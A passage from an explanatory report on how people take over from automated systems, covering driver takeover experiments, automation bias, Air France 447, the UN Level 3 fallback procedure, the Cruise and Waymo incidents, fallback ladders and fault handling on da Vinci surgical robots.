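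The lack of a connection between takeover time and collisions is also weak evidence that takeover time doesn't matter. Participants had 3 seconds and took about 2.75 on average to take over, so a typical participant acted a quarter of a second before reaching the pedestrian, too late for ordinary differences in reaction speed to matter much. An experiment with time budgets of 5 or 8 seconds would be a fairer test.

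Participants in the experiment used a surgical console to drive, and the console also restricted what they could see, so its results have little relevance to surgery. The closest surgical equivalent would be a surgeon who looks away while software performs part of an operation, then has to return to the viewer and act on a scene she hasn't been following. The experiment doesn't apply to a surgeon whose teleoperated robot locks, because she has been watching throughout.

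A closer test would have surgeons supervise automated stitching on a model, interrupt them with true and false alarms, and measure damage to the tissue. It would also need a control group that watched the stitching continuously. Levendovics and colleagues suggest such a group for their own experiment, where it would help separate the effect of texting from the effect of an odd task, steering a car with a surgical robot.

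### When the system gives no warning

In these experiments, the driver heard an alarm. In a silent failure, the automation stops working properly without issuing a takeover request, so the driver has to notice the problem herself. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, cites an experiment in which automation switched off without warning and 75 percent of participants could not keep the car in its lane. It also cites an experiment in which even drivers who were watching the road left their lane.

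Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied a different kind of silent failure, in which the automation keeps driving but hasn't detected a hazard. In a moving simulator, 48 drivers each faced six such failures. The undetected hazards included a pedestrian who emerged from behind a parked car and another who crossed against a red light. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. Drivers did not take over in 32 of 218 recorded events, or about 15 percent. They did worse at night and when something initially hid the hazard.

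The true failure rate is probably higher. The drivers had practised with a silent failure beforehand, so they knew the car could miss things. The simulator also paused as soon as a driver steered or braked, and the researchers counted that response as a successful takeover. On average, drivers responded only about 1.1 seconds before the collision would have occurred, so some might not have avoided it.

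Wang and colleagues also tested whether three displays could help drivers. One drew boxes around the objects the car had recognised, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Another drew the car's planned path on the road, and the third did both. Compared with no display, the boxes alone raised drivers' awareness by 0.61 points on a questionnaire where scores ranged from 2.3 to 7. The combined display did not significantly raise awareness, but it increased drivers' trust in the car by about 21 points on a scale where the average was 46, even though the car was failing to detect pedestrians.

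None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. More aware drivers took over more often, and the researchers suggest that the displays help indirectly, by improving awareness. However, drivers rated their own awareness in a questionnaire after each event, and those who had just caught a failure were likely to feel that they had been aware.

Some cars on the road today give incomplete warnings. Lane keeping assist, which nudges a car back towards the middle of its lane, usually has a dashboard symbol that shows whether the car can detect the lane markings. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) checked this symbol over 39,800 seconds of ordinary driving in 13 car models from three manufacturers. Nobody can say for certain, second by second, whether a camera should have seen the markings, so the study compared the symbol with the confidence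 of a separate camera system and with the driver's steering, which are also imperfect signals. It then used a statistical model to estimate how often each signal was right, based on the pattern of agreement among the three.

By this estimate, the symbol showed a problem in only 47 percent of the seconds when the markings were hard to detect. In half of the episodes when the separate camera had low confidence, the symbol never changed. When the symbol failed to show a problem and the driver wasn't steering, the car's position in its lane varied about 60 percent more over the next 3 seconds than when the symbol and the camera agreed.

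In the model, the three signals make errors independently, but heavy rain could cause errors in both cameras at once. Wandering more within a lane is also not the same as crashing. Even so, a driver who takes a normal-looking dashboard as proof that the car can detect the lane will often be wrong.

Reporting every doubtful moment would create another problem. Yang and colleagues point out that drivers who get repeated warnings for no apparent reason may start to ignore them or switch the feature off.

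### Startle and Air France 447

A loud, unexpected warning can cause a different problem. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. At 2:10:05, the speed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break outside the cockpit. The copilot who was flying announced that he had the controls, as pilots learn to do.

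He then pulled the nose up sharply, much further than is safe at high altitude. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, attributes the first of these actions, the copilot's large inputs, to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude and a change in how the aircraft responded to the controls. It regards his surprise as normal for any crew. Cruising is slow and uneventful, and he was already worried about the weather ahead.

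Startle doesn't explain why he kept pulling the nose up, which the investigators found much harder to understand. They list several possibilities without choosing among them. He may have been absorbed in keeping the wings level, or may have half-consciously carried out a climb he had wanted to make earlier. He may also have had no attention to spare.

The crew had minutes rather than seconds, but much of what they saw and heard was misleading. They received no message that the speed readings were unreliable. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the main stall warning. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and came back, at one point directing the pilots to raise the nose.

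The copilot may have been unsure whether the aircraft was stalling or flying too fast. He applied full thrust, as he might in response to a stall. But 51 seconds after the main stall warning began, he said, "I have the impression we have speed," and cut the engines to idle, which would make sense only if the aircraft were going too fast. When the captain returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, he didn't identify the stall either.

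This was one flight, and the investigators had to infer what the pilots were thinking from recordings. But these pilots weren't the only ones to doubt a stall warning. The investigators also looked at earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost their speed readings, and nearly all the crews who heard the warning had found it surprising and irrelevant. The accident suggests that a longer takeover time budget helps only if the person gets information that can correct a mistaken first impression.

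### Trusting a wrong suggestion

Sometimes a person doesn't take over because they believe the machine is right. This is called automation bias, and *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, from the professional society SAGES, identifies it as a risk for surgeons who use AI.

Morais, Godbole and colleagues measured how surgeons respond to bad advice (*Surgical Endoscopy*, 2026; summarised in *The surgeon in the loop*, from the surgical newsletter STITCHES, 2026). They used 20 still images from robotic gallbladder operations, with overlays that suggested where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, not the output of a working AI system. The 19 surgeons accepted 43 of 71 incorrect suggestions (61 percent) and 77 percent of the correct ones.

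The surgeons could therefore tell good suggestions from bad to some extent, but not well enough to serve as a reliable check. Overtrust may not explain all of the 61 percent, because a surgeon might choose the wrong place to cut on a hard-to-read image even without advice. Measuring the effect of the overlay requires comparing these results with the same surgeons' judgement when the advice is absent or correct.

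*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and others that comes closer to this. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but very experienced radiologists still rated only 46 percent correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82 percent when it was right.

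Both experiments test how people judge advice, not how they take control. The surgeons looked at still pictures, with no moving instruments and no controls to take over. The results matter most for robots at Level 3 on the surgical scale, which generate a plan for the surgeon to approve. A surgeon who approves a bad plan has no reason to take over until something visibly goes wrong.

### Do the remedies work?

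A camera can follow the driver's eyes, and a da Vinci console already detects whether the surgeon's head is in the viewer. How the system should use this information is less obvious. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Merat and others that compared two rules for handing over control. The car handed over either every six minutes or whenever the driver had looked away for 10 seconds. When the automation switched off, drivers were looking at the road about 70 percent of the time under the fixed schedule and 58 percent under the gaze-based rule. A car that responds to inattention by handing over control does so when the driver is least prepared. Reminding her to look up, or allowing her more time, would be safer.

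Eye movements also show where a driver is looking better than they show what she has understood. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* notes that researchers like them because they can be recorded continuously, whereas asking a driver questions interrupts her. *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers’ Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness* (Ding, Murzello and colleagues, 2024) found that drivers with higher awareness scores spread their gaze over more areas. But awareness scores and gaze spread rose together only after the driver had perceived the hazard, which is too late for a system that needs to know beforehand whether she is ready.

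At Level 3, a monitor that constantly calls the driver's attention back to the road also removes the main benefit of the automation, which is that she is allowed to look away.

**Earlier and staged warnings.** Giving drivers more notice has the clearest measured benefit of the remedies here. In the experiment by Samuel and colleagues, when the tone came 8 seconds before the hazard instead of 4, drivers taking back control did as well as those who had been driving all along. A staged warning would use the extra time to let the driver look up before she has to act. Experiments for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, favoured requests that weren't purely visual, and the Gothenburg results suggest keeping written messages short or putting them where the driver can read them without looking down. Pipkorn and colleagues propose projecting them onto the windscreen, but warn that a driver may still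 focus on the message rather than the road behind it.

A car that warns earlier will usually have less evidence that the danger is real, so it will issue more false alarms. In the Óbuda experiment, 6 of 15 participants failed to recognise the last false alarm as the automation's mistake, even though they had experienced one before. False alarms can also teach people to ignore true ones. Changing the timing of warnings doesn't help with a silent failure, because the system doesn't detect the failure and so gives no warning.

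A car could transfer control gradually, reducing its share of the steering over several seconds while the driver starts to steer too. This would address the drift that made even false alarms dangerous on the da Vinci console. However, none of the experiments described here compared a gradual transfer with an abrupt one, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

The main objection is that people can lose track of who is in control, as the Air France 447 accident illustrates. About 90 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the second copilot said he was taking over, took priority and pushed his control stick to the left twice. The first copilot immediately took priority back, and the investigators could not explain why. Neither pilot could easily see what the other was doing with his stick. This happened between two people, but a driver who feels the wheel move under her hands may be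 just as unsure whether she or the car is steering.

The car in the Gothenburg study avoided this confusion by having drivers hold two buttons for 0.6 seconds, after which a voice told them to drive. Everyone knew who was in control, but many drivers were still looking at the dashboard. A good design might combine a clear signal of who is responsible with some continued steering and braking help from the car. Researchers would need to compare it with a plain button press, measuring lane position and missed hazards as well as takeover time.

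Practice makes drivers faster in simulators, but its effect on awareness is less certain. In the Óbuda experiment, awareness scores rose by 0.27 points with each scenario, and participants had fewer collisions in the last two, while takeover times stayed about the same. Everyone met the scenarios in the same order, so the effect of practice is hard to separate from that of scenario difficulty. The last scenario, with a false alarm and no oncoming car, was arguably the easiest. In the Gothenburg on-road study, drivers looked at the road no more after the fourth takeover request than after the first.

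Rehearsal can also prepare people for the wrong emergency. The pilots of Air France 447 had practised a loss of speed readings a few months before. But the exercise did not include the stream of error messages they faced over the Atlantic, and they never started the procedure they had practised. The investigators think the copilot may instead have remembered a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees, which belongs to the stall procedure for take-off. This is a reason to train people with varied and misleading symptoms, so that they practise working out what has failed as well as responding to it. To find out whether such training improves their response to a new kind of failure, an experiment would have to test them on one they had never seen. Hospital teams also have to practise moving the robot, since they may need to get it out of the way.

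Drivers are harder to train for takeovers than pilots in one respect: pilots are supposed to monitor the autopilot, while a Level 3 car is meant to free its driver from monitoring. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took eight professional driving assessors through real traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself, and asked them to think aloud. One theme in their comments was that drivers need continuous awareness of the situation before they can trust the car or act. That is sound advice for an emergency, but drivers who follow it have to supervise a Level 3 car as closely as a Level 2 one.

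## Is stopping a safe response when nobody takes over?

Some drivers will respond to a takeover request too late, and a few won't respond at all. The machine then has to act alone, and designers usually make it stop. A stopped machine can't run into anything, and stopping often removes the deadline, which gives people time to work out what went wrong.

This only helps if the stopped system is less dangerous than the moving one. Roughly, stopping is the better choice when:

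risk of the stopping manoeuvre + (risk per minute while stopped × minutes until help arrives) < risk of carrying on

A car that loses a sensor near a quiet lay-by easily meets this condition. If the same car stops in the fast lane of a motorway, another vehicle could hit it until someone moves it. An aircraft in flight can't stop. A locked surgical robot can leave a patient bleeding, so the team has to choose whether to convert or abort.

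### Emergency stops on industrial machines

Factory machines have a red emergency stop button for this purpose. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, requires an emergency stop to be either category 0 or category 1. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the motors have brought the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts it.

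Category 0 needs almost nothing to work. Even if the software has crashed or a sensor is giving false readings, cutting the power stops the motors from driving the machine. But some machines need power to stay safe. A scrapyard crane that lifts with an electromagnet drops its load when the current stops, and so can a robot that holds boxes by suction. A box that falls from 1.5 metres reaches the floor in just over half a second, too fast for most people underneath to get out of the way. Many robot arms have brakes that electricity holds open and springs push closed, so a power cut locks the joints. These brakes hold the arm up but don't stop a suction gripper from dropping its load.

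Two-legged robots have a similar problem because they balance by constantly adjusting their joints. One that loses power while standing is likely to topple, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. A category 1 stop could let the robot crouch or put down its load before the power goes off. However, it relies on the motors and the balance software, and either may be the reason someone wanted to stop the robot. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power if the controlled stop takes too long.

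### What a Level 3 car does when its driver doesn't respond

Cars can also either stop at once or stop under control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out the procedure for Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

The car must check throughout the trip that the driver could take over. It must treat her as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns her, and if she still does nothing, it must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds. Leaving the seat for more than a second or undoing the seat belt also triggers a request.

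The timing of other takeover requests depends on whether the problem is expected. If it is, as with the end of the permitted road, the car must issue the request early enough that it could still stop before getting there. If the problem is unexpected, such as bad weather or a fault, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

The sequence below shows what happens if the driver ignores the request at 130 km/h. The distances assume that the car holds its speed until it starts to brake, and then brakes at the normal limit.

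| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual request, adds sound or vibration, and shuts off any film on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Escalates the request and adds a vibration or similar physical warning | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre: hazard lights on, braking normally at no more than 4 m/s² | 361 m |
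| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

During the first 10 seconds, the regulation requires the car to keep driving. It may slow down but mustn't stop unless something such as a blocked road forces it to. It must also avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Even if the driver doesn't wake up, it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. When a collision is imminent, the car can brake as hard as it can without waiting for the 10 seconds to pass.

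The minimum risk manoeuvre is the automatic stop. The car should stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which might be the hard shoulder. A car that can't change lanes by itself during the manoeuvre may only operate at up to 60 km/h, and it stops in its own lane. Cars that operate at higher speeds must be able to change lanes, but may still stop in their own lane if moving over would be more dangerous.

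The driver can still take over while the car is braking. If she only takes hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that she is attentive, for example that she is looking mainly at the road or the mirrors, before the automation switches off. The car may then correct her steering for a while, gradually reducing its help. Once the car has stopped, the automation switches off and the hazard lights stay on. The car can't move again without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until she restarts the engine.

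With a severe failure the car may skip the wait and begin the manoeuvre immediately. It may also brake harder than 4 m/s².

The 10 seconds are therefore a minimum, and the driver has longer before the car comes to rest. In the earlier illustration, about 2,700 drivers in a million had not acted after 10 seconds. On the same curve, that falls to about 17 in a million after 19 seconds. The automatic stop is mostly for drivers the curve doesn't cover, such as those who have fallen asleep or become ill. If a driver falls asleep just after showing signs of being available, up to 55 seconds could pass before the car must be allowed to brake (30 for the check, 15 for the warning and 10 for the request). At 130 km/h, the car would drive itself normally for about 2 kilometres in that time.

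The time limits in this procedure appear stable. *UN R157* (2022), from the vehicle regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises four later supplements, which concern matters such as electromagnetic interference and lane changes by heavy vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a UN working group supported another proposal in September 2026, on how manufacturers keep their safety management up to date.

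### Level 3 cars on sale in late 2026

Few people can buy a car that follows this procedure. Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the first companies to sell Level 3 systems in Europe, and both are cutting back. BMW plans to stop offering its Personal Pilot L3 on the 7 Series, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report from August. Mercedes is dropping Level 3 from its new cars in the United States and pausing development, according to Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США*, a Ukrainian report from November. Stellantis announced in February 2025 that its system was ready, but shelved it before selling any cars with it.

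China is moving the other way, from a low base. The government approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025. By mid-October 2026, a fleet of one of these models, the Arcfox AlphaS, had driven more than 150,000 km, according to Xinhua's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). About ten private cars cover that distance in a year. Faster systems are still being tested. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD has several test cars on the road. Guangdong province is urging carmakers to apply for approval, according to Gasgoo's *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots* (2026). TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) covers the country's first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, which has now been published.

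The analysts whom 快科技 cites blame high costs, a narrow range of permitted conditions and drivers who seldom get to use the feature. A manufacturer also takes on some of the legal responsibility when its car does the driving. Mercedes is focusing on a system that works in more places but needs constant supervision. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) calls it "Level 2++", a label that isn't on the SAE scale. Because the driver is always the fallback, the manufacturer avoids much of the cost of an automatic fallback, but drivers who let their attention wander are a bigger danger.

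### Two cases where stopping caused harm

Driverless taxis have no driver to take over, so they depend on their own fallback and on staff in a remote centre. Two incidents in San Francisco show how this can go wrong.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped with her trapped underneath. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries. Cruise later explained in a recall notice filed with NHTSA that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over out of traffic.

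Pulling over is usually safer than staying stopped in the road, which is why the UN regulation encourages it. In this crash, staying put after the first stop would have been safer, but the car moved again because its software had misidentified what it hit. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, judged that an attentive human driver would have realised something had happened and wouldn't have driven on without checking. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay stopped after this kind of collision.

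On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of the city, and the traffic lights went out. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and stayed there. According to Waymo, its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they drove through more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm its assessment of the situation. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

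Waiting a few seconds is a sensible precaution for one car at one junction, but the trouble came when many cars needed the same people at once. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive (these numbers are invented), the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. Adding staff would help, but a bigger power cut would overwhelm them too. Waymo instead decided to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with fewer requests.

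Many definitions of a safe stop leave out both the manoeuvre, which caused the harm in the Cruise case, and the time spent standing still, which caused it in the Waymo case. In January 2020, BSI defined a minimal risk condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision is as low as possible. By June it had changed this to a "stable, stopped condition", according to BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020). The newer wording is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a car has stopped, but it makes stopping sound like the goal. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term "minimal risk condition" ambiguous because it covers both where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

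The ambiguity remains in newer rules. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted its first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They depend more on a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe, and on monitoring cars in use, than on pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Countries can still opt out of the version that applies to vehicle approvals (United Nations notice, 2026). Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would accept a stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, as long as the car is stationary with its parking brake on.

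SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes clarifying that cars must aim for a safe location whether or not they have a driver to fall back on. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a note on the reporting rules, notes that manufacturers don't have to report a stop in an unsafe place as a failure to reach the required state, and that the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. A regulator who relied on reports of such failures could miss a fleet of cars that regularly stopped across junctions.

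### Systems that keep working in reduced form

An airliner has to keep flying after a fault, so its designers let it lose functions in steps. On Airbus aircraft such as the A330, computers use rules called control laws to translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the surfaces that steer the aircraft.

In normal law, the computers limit what the pilot can do. If she pulls the stick fully back, the aircraft pitches up only as far as it can without stalling. After certain faults, such as the loss of reliable speed readings, the computers can no longer calculate all of those limits. They then switch to alternate law, in which the aircraft handles in much the same way but without some of the protections. In direct law, the control surfaces move in proportion to the stick. If all the computers fail, the pilots can use the pedals and a wheel that adjusts the tail to hold the aircraft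 roughly steady while they try to restore the computers.

Each step needs less information and fewer working computers than the one before, and leaves the pilots with more to do. This is better than losing control altogether, but it makes a sudden takeover harder. The pilots have to notice which law they are in and remember which protections they no longer have, often in the same few seconds that the autopilot disconnects. On Air France 447, the switch to alternate law removed the protection that would have kept the aircraft from stalling.

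A nuclear reactor is safe after shutdown only if it can still be cooled. Shutting it down stops the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at about 6 percent of full power at first and still around half a percent a day later. In a reactor that produces 3,400 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 17 megawatts, enough to boil away about 7 litres of water a second. At Fukushima in 2011, the three reactors that were running shut down as designed when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling them, and all three melted down.

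Designers of nuclear plants deal with this by giving the plant a period in which it needs no help. Many countries expect a plant to cope with the accidents it was designed for for about 30 minutes without any action by its operators. Westinghouse's AP1000 extends this to 72 hours without mains power or diesel generators. Its valves open using stored energy or because the power has failed. Water inside the steel containment shell around the reactor absorbs heat from the core and turns to steam, which condenses on the inside of the shell and runs back down. More water flows by gravity from a tank on the roof to cool the outside of the shell, and somebody has to refill this tank after three days.

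The operators still have to act at the end of this period, but they no longer need to take over quickly. A driver with 10 seconds has to act on her first impression, while in 72 hours the plant's staff can check their instruments against one another, change shifts, and call in people who don't share the first team's assumptions. The delay also makes hasty action less tempting. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling that the automatic systems had started, and part of the core melted.

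The 72 hours apply to the accidents that the designers planned for, and they depend on large tanks of water above the reactor. A car has no such reserve, but it could also be designed to stay safe without prompt human action. If it could drive on with a backup sensor and park at the next service area, the sleeping driver would not have to wake up in time to take over. Level 4 requires roughly this capability, which costs more than a system that stops in its lane after 10 seconds.

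### Fallback ladders

Most machines can respond to a fault in more than one way. A fallback ladder lists these responses in order, starting with the one that preserves the most of the task. If a response fails or isn't possible, the machine or its operator moves to the next. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use machine learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that a failure can leave a robot in a position from which its original plan can't continue. The robot then needs a way to recover, end the task safely or get help.

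Each response on the ladder should work without the part whose failure made it necessary. Cruise's car broke this rule by choosing its response to the crash with the same software that had misread it. Waymo's cars broke it too, because the power cut that confused them also overwhelmed the remote staff they fell back on. Stopping maneuvers also differ in what they need to work. The standard from ISO (2024) distinguishes a straight stop from an in-lane stop, and a car that has lost sight of the lane markings may only be able to manage the straight one.

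Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*. They built a robot that tightens bolts to join pipes in places people prefer to avoid, such as nuclear facilities. Its arm carries a camera and a motorised socket, called a bolt driver. The robot approaches the bolt, finds its exact position, fits the socket over it, tightens it, loosens its grip and moves away. After each step, a person at a separate workstation checks the result and decides whether to continue.

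The arm can move in six independent ways, and lining up the socket with the bolt uses only five. The bolt driver normally does the turning. If it breaks, the arm can turn the bolt by rotating the whole tool, which gives the system a way to finish the job without the broken part. Its responses can be arranged like this:

| Response to a fault | What it can do without | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
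| Return to the last safe position and repeat the step automatically | Nothing, so it only cures passing faults | The whole system |
| A person steers the arm onto the bolt by remote control | Automatic bolt-finding | Arm, camera, network, bolt driver |
| A person turns the bolt with the arm | The bolt driver's motor | Arm, camera, network |
| The robot stays stopped while people make a new plan | The remote operator and the network | An arm that can hold its position |

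The second and third responses are conversions, and the last is an abort.

Pagliara and colleagues tested the third response 20 times, with one experienced operator. The operator steered the arm with a stylus that passed on the forces the arm met, while watching the camera picture and a live reading of how tight the bolt was. The arm's joints have a limited range, so the operator had to turn the bolt part of the way, take the socket off, turn the arm back and repeat. Taking manual control, from stopping the robot to steering it effectively with the stylus, took between 3 and 10 seconds. The operator tightened the bolt in 19 of the 20 trials.

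Those times look similar to drivers' takeover times, but they come from an easier task. Timing started when the robot stopped, so it left out the time needed to notice the fault. The operator had trained on the device and knew that the bolt driver wouldn't work. Most importantly, nothing got worse during the wait, whereas a car at 130 km/h travels about 250 metres further in 10 seconds than in 3. Pagliara and colleagues say they could shorten the handover by having the stylus line itself up with the socket automatically, but this would add another part that could fail. Leaving it out seems right when there is no deadline.

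The handover is also short compared with the work that follows. The researchers cite a study of remotely controlled bolting at JET, a fusion experiment in England. The median time was between 163 and 240 seconds per bolt, and a single hitch could last more than 10 minutes.

In the failed trial, the arm collided with itself and the operator didn't notice, although the screen showed the arm's full posture. The operator was concentrating on the bolt, so this looks like a lapse of situation awareness during the recovery. The robot stopped, and someone could have tried again. Nineteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 75 percent, even for this one operator.

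The same experiments show why it helps to need the ladder less often. In 40 further trials, the researchers made the robot push a misaligned socket against the bolt. When the arm was rigid, the peak force averaged 163 newtons, and the safety stop went off all 20 times and needed a manual reset each time. When the software let the arm give way under pressure, the peak force averaged 50 newtons and the safety stop never went off.

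Both manual responses on the ladder depend on the arm and the network. If the arm's motors fail, the robot can only stay where it is until somebody goes in to fix it, which might take weeks to arrange in a radioactive area. Automatic bolting systems can leave people with fewer ways to respond. Pagliara and colleagues describe one that reliably detects five kinds of failure but, for four of them, calls for a person without giving that person any way to act.

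The researchers plan to repeat their tests with several operators. It would be worth giving those operators unexpected faults, including some in the arm, and starting the timer when each fault occurs.

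## What happens when a surgical robot fails during an operation?

When a da Vinci robot detects a fault, it locks its arms and stays still until people act. The bolting robot did much the same, but a surgical robot's instruments are inside a patient, and one of them may be gripping a blood vessel. The team's options depend on what still works. They can quickly replace a broken pair of scissors, but if the console is dead, they have to finish the operation without the robot.

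### What still works after a failure

Intuitive Surgical's *da Vinci Si* (2014), a draft user manual for an older model, explains how the robot behaves after a fault. The table is mostly based on it.

| What has failed | What the robot does | What staff can do |
|---|---|---|
| One instrument | The other instruments and the camera keep working | Open the instrument's jaws with a release tool, pull it out and fit another |
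| One arm | All the arms lock until someone clears the fault or disables the faulty arm | Move the disabled arm out of the way by hand |
| The picture | The surgeon can no longer see the instruments | Check the lamp and cables, or clean or change the endoscope (the camera's viewing tube) |
| The system, recoverably | All the arms lock, an alarm sounds and a message appears | Deal with the cause and touch "Recover" |
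| The system, unrecoverably | All the arms lock until someone restarts the robot | Open the jaws by hand, take out the instruments and restart, or move the robot away |
| All power | The arms stop but still resist movement | Push the arms away by force |

None of the faults Intuitive Surgical describes makes the arms go limp. Holding still is a sensible default because a loose arm could drag a blade across tissue, but it also means closed jaws stay closed. The jaws may grip less tightly after an emergency stop, so a team shouldn't count on a locked instrument to keep a bleeding vessel shut.

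To open the jaws by hand, someone presses the emergency stop on the console. A colleague at the bedside then fits a small tool into the instrument and gives it about a quarter turn. Most instruments open anticlockwise but a few open clockwise, and turning the tool the wrong way can make the instrument move unexpectedly. Staff have to watch the tissue while they do this, which is difficult if the video has also failed. On the single-port da Vinci SP, the release is a dial on the instrument, according to Intuitive Surgical's manual.

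A broken instrument leaves the rest of the robot usable, but it can injure the patient directly. In a 2024 letter to hospitals, Intuitive warned that the cables that move an instrument's jaws can fray or snap, causing a loss of grip or shedding tungsten particles. It had found no new or more severe harm from this and said hospitals could keep using the instruments. *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) describes scissor tips and jaw covers that came off during surgery. In some cases nobody noticed the missing piece until a later scan or case review.

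The effect of losing an arm depends on what the arm was doing. Intuitive Surgical's *Faults on the da Vinci Xi Surgical System Patient Cart Arms* (2015) concerns a fault in which two sensors on the same joint give different positions for it. If the fault persists, staff disable the arm, and the surgeon can continue with the other three arms, abort the operation, or convert. ECRI Institute's *Intuitive—da Vinci X and Xi Surgical Systems* (2018) reports similar advice for a later arm fault.

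Surgeons have both operated with fewer arms and switched to laparoscopy. *Utility guideline and considerations for the novel Hugo™ RAS (robotic-assisted surgery) system* describes a bowel operation with Hugo, a robot made by Medtronic, that went ahead on three arms without problems. *Robotic malfunction during live robotic urologic surgery* describes a prostate removal, demonstrated live to a congress in Turkey in 2011, in which the right arm failed and the surgeons finished laparoscopically. An arm that only holds tissue aside is presumably easier to do without than one that cuts and sews.

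An arm can also be close to failing without the hospital knowing. In 2022, after failures in the ball screws that drive instruments in and out of the patient, Intuitive introduced a test for bent screws. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026), the test did not show service technicians whether an arm had passed, so arms that failed it stayed in use. In November 2025, Intuitive told hospitals to stop using the affected robots immediately.

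If the picture disappears, the surgeon can't safely move the instruments, even if they still work. The da Vinci Si manual suggests checking first for simple causes, such as a burned-out lamp or a disconnected cable. Staff can change the lamp without tools, but according to the instructions they should let it cool for 10 minutes first, which is a long wait with instruments inside a patient.

A fault in a part unrelated to the instruments can still interrupt surgery. On some da Vinci 5 consoles, a faulty connector can stop the surgeon from adjusting the viewer, armrest and pedals. This may lead the team to delay, abort or convert the operation, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci 5* (2025).

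### The team's options

*Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)* recommends trying to clear the fault, then restarting, and converting only if repeated restarts fail. Intuitive's documents fill in the other options. From the least disruptive to the most, they are roughly:

1. **Clear the fault.** After someone touches "Recover", the robot takes two seconds to resume. If the cause is still there, it locks again. Staff should understand the fault first, because overriding it blindly can make an arm jump by up to 2 cm.
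2. **Restart the robot.** Staff must first take out all the instruments, though the endoscope can stay in. The picture disappears during the restart.
3. **Replace the part.** This works for instruments, endoscopes and lamps, but seldom for an arm or a console.
4. **Continue with fewer arms.** Staff can't bring a disabled arm back into use without restarting the robot.
5. **Convert to laparoscopic surgery.** The team can often use the ports that are already in place.
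6. **Convert to open surgery.** This is more invasive than laparoscopy.
7. **Postpone the operation.** This is simplest if the team finds the fault before the first incision.

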